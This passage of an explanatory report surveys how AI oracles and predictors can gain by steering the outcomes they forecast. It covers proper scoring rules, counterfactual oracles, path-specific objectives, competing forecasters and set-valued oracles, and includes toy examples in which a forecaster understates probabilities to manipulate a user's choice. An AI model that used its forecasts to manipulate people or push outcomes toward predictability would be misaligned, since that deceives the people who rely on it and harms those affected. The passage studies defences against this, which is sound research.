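When the benefit conflicts with predictability, the weight matters more. In the price example, suppose customers lose c for each percentage point of price rises. The objective is (1 − θ)² + cθ, and the optimal forecast is 1 − c/2. With c = 0.5, prices still rise by 0.75% on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.25. The association avoids influencing prices only if c is at least 2.

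A welfare term can allow a good collapse and exclude a bad one, which constraints on the shape of the data can't do. But it blocks or ignores any benefit that u doesn't measure. For example, if u counts diplomas, raising the number through easier exams looks as good as raising it through better teaching.

### Choosing the baseline and predicting the data

Apart from a variance floor, most of these constraints need a baseline, and choosing one is partly a value judgement. A hospital could use survival rates from before deployment, under its current model, or under the best available care. Carroll and colleagues' two baselines conflict in their simulation because natural preferences drift away from the initial ones. If the company that deploys the model also picks the baseline, it can choose one close to the population it prefers. A regulator could fix the baseline instead, but an old one may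 preserve conditions nobody wants.

Updating the baseline at every release removes most of the protection. Suppose the association in the price example uses the Wasserstein penalty with λ = 1 but measures distance from the data under its previous forecast. The standard deviation would stay at 0.67 with a fixed baseline, but now each release multiplies it by two thirds. Each change looks modest compared with the previous release, yet after ten releases the standard deviation is below 0.02.

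A developer also has to predict D(θ) for models that nobody has deployed, which Cyffers and colleagues consider generally infeasible. Many existing methods need repeated deployments, but in practice a developer may deploy a model only once, after training it fully. This is one reason they study parameter penalties, which need only a rough idea of how strongly people respond.

Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on users' past choices, use it to simulate how users would react to a new recommender, and calculate the penalty from the simulation. The network has to infer preferences from clicks, so the developer must first assume how preferences determine choices. Past data from many different recommenders help, because a new one may lead users into situations that the old ones never produced.

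In their experiments, the simulated users were accurate enough to train a penalised recommender nearly as good as one trained on the true users. The simulated users were less reliable for judging how harmful a recommender was. For the unpenalised long-term recommender, the estimated value under natural preferences was 2.05, but the true value was −1.09. The estimates still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but a developer who required only a positive value would have approved both.

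## Can training remove the reward for steering?

A developer can change how a predictor is scored instead of constraining the data, so that the predictor gains nothing by influencing the outcomes it predicts. Much of this work concerns oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that an oracle can still affect the world, because people act on its answers.

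Suppose developers score an oracle with a strictly proper loss on what happens after people read its forecast. The expected loss is the entropy of the outcome plus the divergence of the forecast from the outcome's true distribution, so the oracle can lower its loss by making the outcome more certain. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that a powerful oracle could push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, and that in the worst case dead people are more predictable than living ones.

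One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This leaves little room for a manipulative message, but it doesn't remove the reward for steering. In the earlier bank-run example, the single word "yes" might be enough to start a run.

### How inaccurate is the best-scoring forecast?

Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether the best-scoring forecast is at least honest, meaning that it matches what the oracle expects to happen once people have read it. For a yes-or-no event, let f(p) be the actual probability after a forecast of p, and let H be the entropy curve of the loss. The expected loss is the height, at f(p), of the line tangent to the curve at p:

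H(p) + H′(p)(f(p) − p).

As p changes, the slope of this expected loss is

f′(p)H′(p) + H″(p)(f(p) − p).

At a self-fulfilling forecast, f(p) = p, so only the first term remains. That term is zero only if a small change in the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, or if the entropy curve is flat at that point. Otherwise the oracle can lower its loss by moving its forecast slightly away from the truth.

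Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under every strictly proper loss, even when the population responds weakly and has only one self-fulfilling forecast. They also show that if the population's response is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best forecast almost never comes true exactly. That result covers only forecasts that give every outcome some probability, so it doesn't rule out a self-fulfilling forecast that one outcome is certain.

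Setting the slope to zero gives the size of the error:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × H′(p)/H″(p).

The error is larger when the outcome responds strongly to the forecast (f′) and when a more extreme outcome lowers the entropy quickly (H′), and smaller when the loss penalises inaccuracy heavily (H″). Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper bound that depends on the same three quantities and holds for any number of outcomes. If a change in the forecast always moves the outcome by at most L times as much, with L < 1, dividing this bound by 1 − L gives a bound on the distance to the self-fulfilling forecast.

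With the Brier score, the formula becomes f′(p) × (p − 1/2). In the first version of the coin model, the response strength was 0.3 and the optimal forecast was 0.75, so the error is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. This matches the gap between the forecast of 0.75 and the true probability of 0.675.

The choice of loss affects how far the best-scoring forecast is from the actual rate. In the drug example with a baseline cure rate of 60% and a response strength of 0.5, the Brier score is lowest at a forecast of 100%, when the actual rate is 80%. The logarithmic loss is lowest at a forecast of about 82%, when the actual rate is about 71%, so the forecast is still 11 percentage points too high. The logarithmic loss is never lowest at 100% unless the cure is certain, because a single failure would then make the loss infinite.

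The simulations of yes-or-no events by Oesterheld and colleagues use the same kind of response as the drug example. Under the Brier score, the largest error equals their bound for response strengths up to one half, and it reaches 25 percentage points at one half. At higher strengths the largest error falls, because the outcome follows the forecast more closely.

They also simulated about 950 random linear responses with five possible outcomes, measuring error as the Euclidean distance between the forecast and actual probabilities. The mean error was 0.10 and the median 0.076. On average, the best forecast was 0.15 away from the self-fulfilling one. These toy populations show that sizeable errors are easy to produce, but not how large they would be in practice.

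### Choosing a better loss

For yes-or-no events, the formula suggests choosing a loss with a small ratio H′/H″. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with exponential functions. If the entropy curve is −e^(Kp)/K, the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most the response strength divided by K. With K = 50, the best forecast in the drug example is 62%, and the actual cure rate is 61%.

However, this loss penalises the same small error about 4,000 times as much near a probability of two thirds as near one half. An AI trained this way might therefore learn almost nothing about events with probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every loss with such a guarantee penalises errors very unevenly, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the guarantee gets tighter.

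The exponential loss also strongly favours some self-fulfilling forecasts over others. Its entropy falls all the way from p = 0 to p = 1, so it rewards making the event happen. In the bank-run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-fulfilling, the best forecast with K = 50 is about 93%, and the actual probability of a run is about 92%. If the developer replaces p with 1 − p in the loss, the best forecast is about 9% and the actual probability about 10%. Both forecasts are nearly honest, but the developer's choice of loss determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

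With three or more outcomes, no proper loss can make the error arbitrarily small for every population with a given response strength. Forecasts of three outcomes fill a triangle instead of a line, so the oracle can move its forecast sideways, along a contour where the entropy curve (now a surface) has a constant height. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a population that responds to such a move by shifting towards outcomes with lower entropy. A small sideways move away from the honest forecast adds little to the loss through inaccuracy, and reduces it by more because the outcome becomes easier to predict. For weak responses, their construction forces an error of only about 1.3% of the response strength, so it doesn't show that the unavoidable error is large.

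A developer could also stop rewarding low entropy and score only the divergence. Boeken and colleagues show that this makes correct forecasts optimal whenever they exist, provided the developer has an unbiased estimate of the divergence. For example, suppose a company publishes one forecast p and observes two independent patients with outcomes Y₁ and Y₂. The product

(p − Y₁)(p − Y₂)

has an average of (p − q)², where q is the actual cure rate. A forecast of 60% in the drug example now has an expected score of 0, and a forecast of 100% has one of 0.04, so the honest forecast is better.

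The product requires at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, which a one-off event such as a particular bank run can't provide. The score also treats all self-fulfilling forecasts as equally good, including those that cause a harmful collapse, and stability doesn't distinguish between them either.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle, proposed by Armstrong and O'Rourke, avoids the problem by scoring forecasts only when they can't affect the outcome. Each question goes through these steps:

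1. The oracle gives its answer before it knows whether anyone will read it.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure event" occurs. The system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and scores the answer automatically.
3. If there is no erasure, the episode ends and the oracle gets a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.

An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward when people read it. When it does get a reward, nobody has read the answer, so the answer can't have changed the outcome. If D₀ is the distribution of outcomes without a published answer, the expected loss is

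probability of erasure × Risk(θ, D₀).

The model's parameters θ affect the prediction but not the data. This is ordinary supervised learning, and with a proper loss the best prediction is the true probability, or average, in the erased cases.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits range from 0 to 25. With one, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased cases, and its error on those fell to zero.

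A counterfactual oracle can perfectly predict what happens when its forecast is erased before anyone reads it, yet still be wrong when the forecast is published. If a company would have made a profit of 6 with the forecast erased, the oracle correctly predicts 6 for that case, but publishing the forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The self-fulfilling forecast would be 10.5. Across all 26 companies, a perfect counterfactual oracle has a mean squared error of about 19 when people read its forecasts.

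Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers it a basic flaw that the answer describes a world its readers are not in, and that they knew this would be so when they asked. But for warnings, people may want such an answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them avoid the danger, so that the predictions don't come true.

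In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit provides extra care when an oracle predicts a risk of death above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. An oracle that minimises its error after publication predicts exactly 70%, so the patients get no extra care and 90% of them die. A counterfactual oracle predicts 90%, so the patients get the extra care and 20% of them die.

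Collecting the scored cases can harm patients, though. If the hospital erases one forecast in ten and has no other way to identify these patients, nine of every ten patients with erased forecasts die instead of two. That is seven extra deaths per hundred patients. Erasing fewer forecasts would cause fewer deaths but also provide less training data. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant where erasures happen only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning. The hospital then doesn't have to hide any real forecasts, but the oracle's answers depend on how well that model describes a world without forecasts.

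The design also has to keep other forecasts from influencing the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world where people read the second one's answer. Also, in the price example, if last year's forecast has already made firms' price rises bunch together, hiding this year's forecast doesn't necessarily restore the original spread.

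### Ignoring one route to a better score

A developer may want to remove the reward for changing some parts of the world but not others. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide an agent's environment into "delicate" parts, such as people's political beliefs, and the rest. A part is delicate if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action on it can easily cause harm. Their method trains the agent on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. To score an action, the method sets the delicate part to the value it would have had under some default action.

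In one example, an agent has to fetch an ice cream. The long way earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is delicate, the method scores every plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing them then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it uses the actual situation as its new starting point.

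Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate part. The agent can still change it as a side effect, so they add a third condition, stability, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate part are unlikely to harm it.

When a predictor's outcome is delicate, the method scores the predictor on Risk(θ, D(φ)), where φ is a fixed default model. This keeps the learning term of performative risk and drops the steering term. The counterfactual oracle does the same, with "publish nothing" as the default. In the coin model with the stronger response, a forecast of certainty has an expected squared error of 0.4 on baseline data and an accurate forecast has 0.24, so the method doesn't reward the collapse.

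Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They treated users' interests as delicate and compared three defaults: each user's initial interests, the interests that would develop under random recommendations, and a simple rule for how interests drift. All three slowed the change in interests without noticeably reducing accuracy. Interests still changed, as they did even under random recommendations, because the simulated users always become more interested in whatever they see.

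The researchers did not treat users' loyalty as delicate, because they consider it acceptable for a site to win loyal users through good service. Loyalty changed about as fast as before. In this simulation, loyalty determines who visits the site, and the method protects only what the developer has listed as delicate, so it still rewards population collapse unless the developer also lists the mix of users.

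The method also requires a causal model of the environment. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone generally can't show how much of an effect passed through the delicate part, so the developer has to simulate it or make further assumptions.

### Making two forecasters compete

If a forecast affects the outcome only through somebody's decision, the forecaster can make a separate prediction for each possible decision. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this when it predicts temperatures under several emission scenarios. Boeken and colleagues show that each of these conditional predictions then has a correct answer that the forecast can't change.

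The forecaster can still influence which decision people take. In the earlier two-option example, which Hudson credits to Othman and Sandholm (2010), the user picked whichever option had the higher forecast. The forecaster understated the first option's probability as 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the user picked the second, where the event had a probability of 0.25 and was easier to predict.

Hudson prevents this by having two forecasters compete. Each one's score is its own loss minus the other's, so one can gain only what the other loses. If the outcome has entropy H, and the forecasters A and B have divergences d(A) and d(B), A's score is

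[H + d(A)] − [H + d(B)] = d(A) − d(B).

The entropy cancels, so making the outcome more predictable gives neither forecaster an advantage over the other. With more than two forecasters, each one's score is its own loss minus the average loss of the others.

The user also needs a suitable decision rule. Under Hudson's main rule, the user considers the most favourable forecast anyone made for each option, then picks the option whose forecast is best. The table shows how this works in the example, where lower scores are better for A.

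| Forecasts | Option the user picks | A's loss | B's loss | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | First | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A understates the first option as 0.2 | First | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| A overstates the second option as 0.8 | Second | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Both understate the first option as 0.2 | Second | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

In the last row, both forecasters lie to manipulate the user. This is not an equilibrium, because B could do better by switching to an honest forecast. The user would then pick the first option, and B would beat A by 0.09.

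Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the user picks the option they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and every forecast for that option is honest. The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities and that the user sticks to the decision rule. Forecasts for the other options can still be wrong, because nobody observes what would have happened under them. A second theorem shows that, among losses that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can guarantee this result.

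The options must also be detailed enough. If someone asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast that they won't enjoy the meal might make them order something cheap, so the forecast still affects the outcome by changing what they order. More detailed options solve this. If there are many, the user can compare one half with the other and repeat with the better half, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

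To test the theory, Hudson simulated a user with eight possible actions, each with eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately allowed models to learn how their predictions would affect the user's choice. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions the user took, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. In one version, the model competed against a slightly different copy of itself, which removed the manipulation faster than removing the reward for influencing the choice. The experiment did not use real-world data, and Hudson names this as a next step.

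The user's preferences now determine whether an outcome becomes certain. A hospital that wants patients to survive would choose an action that saves everyone, if one exists. A lender that prefers predictable borrowers could still choose a policy that drives away everyone with an erratic income, and honest forecasts would help it find such a policy.

### Reporting a range of answers

Another approach lets the oracle predict how people will react to its answers, but doesn't reward it for those reactions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, as part of a design called Scientist AI. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Developers never use the consequences of its predictions as a training signal or to select the next predictor.

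Bengio and colleagues argue that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because causing a particular harm would take many coordinated wrong answers and nothing in training rewards that coordination. They prove a bound on the probability of getting such a predictor, under assumptions about the training process and how rare dangerous predictors are. The bound doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or misuse. One important step is converting raw text into labelled claims, and they specify what this step must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

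When several forecasts would come true, something still has to choose between them. Heitzig worries that a capable system could use this choice to bring about the outcomes it prefers. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule.

The rule starts with the probability of the event if the oracle gives no answer. It adds the probability that would result from announcing that value, then adds the probabilities that would result from announcing any part of the set so far, and repeats this last step until the set stops growing. Heitzig uses a theorem from lattice theory to prove that a smallest self-consistent set always exists. If people accept any part of the reported set and act on it, the resulting probability is still in the set.

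The answer is simplest when it must be an interval. Suppose that higher forecasts never lower the probability of the event, that the response is continuous, and that the reaction to a range always lies within the reactions to its individual values. The interval then runs from the probability without a forecast to the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated updating would reach from there. In the bank-run example, if a run has a 30% probability without a forecast, the oracle reports "10% to 30%". If the probability is 70%, the oracle reports "70% to 90%".

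The oracle can't choose the more predictable end, but its answer may be too wide to be useful. The answer can also leave out self-fulfilling forecasts that repeated updating wouldn't reach. Heitzig offers a wider version that includes all self-fulfilling forecasts. In the bank-run example, that version would have to cover everything from 10% to 90%.

Inside the system, a separate model predicts how people would react to each possible report, and developers score that model on accuracy alone. This avoids rewarding steering only if training doesn't adjust the model according to which report the rule chooses. Heitzig also leaves open a data problem. People react only to the report that the oracle actually makes, so the model gets no direct evidence about how they would react to the others.

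### Would each scheme still reward certainty?

The coin model with the stronger response is a hard test. In its loan version, 60% of the applicants with better prospects repay without a forecast. If the bank publishes a forecast of p, the share who repay becomes 0.2 + 0.8p, so the only self-fulfilling forecast is 100%. The table shows what each scheme favours.

| Scheme | Best forecast | Share who repay |
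|---|---|---|
| Brier score after publication | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential loss, K = 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed exponential loss, K = 50 | 92% | 93.6% |
| Divergence only | 100% | 100% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 60% | 68% |
| Path-specific objective, outcome delicate | 60% | 68% |
| Set-valued oracle, interval version | 60% to 100% | Between 68% and 100% |

The Brier score and the first exponential loss reward certainty itself. Scoring only the divergence doesn't reward certainty, but it leads to the same collapse because no other forecast is accurate. The reversed exponential loss favours less repayment, but it also rewards accuracy, which still brings repayment close to 100%. In this population, no single public forecast is both accurate and far from a collapse.

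The counterfactual oracle and the path-specific objective avoid the collapse, but their forecast is 8 percentage points too low for the people who read it. The set-valued oracle includes the collapse in its answer without favouring it, and the outcome then depends on how people interpret the range. Joint scoring needs a decision to condition on. If the bank could choose between a policy with 60% repayment and one with 100%, honest forecasters would report both rates, and the bank would choose according to its own preferences.

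A company can also bring back the reward for steering after training. Suppose it trains several counterfactual oracles, publishes their forecasts to separate groups of applicants, and keeps the one with the lowest error. An oracle that correctly learned the 60% baseline has an expected squared error of 0.224 after publication. One that mistakenly learned 65% has an error of about 0.207, because its higher forecast makes repayment more certain. The company would keep the second oracle, even though the first was more accurate on the cases used to train both.
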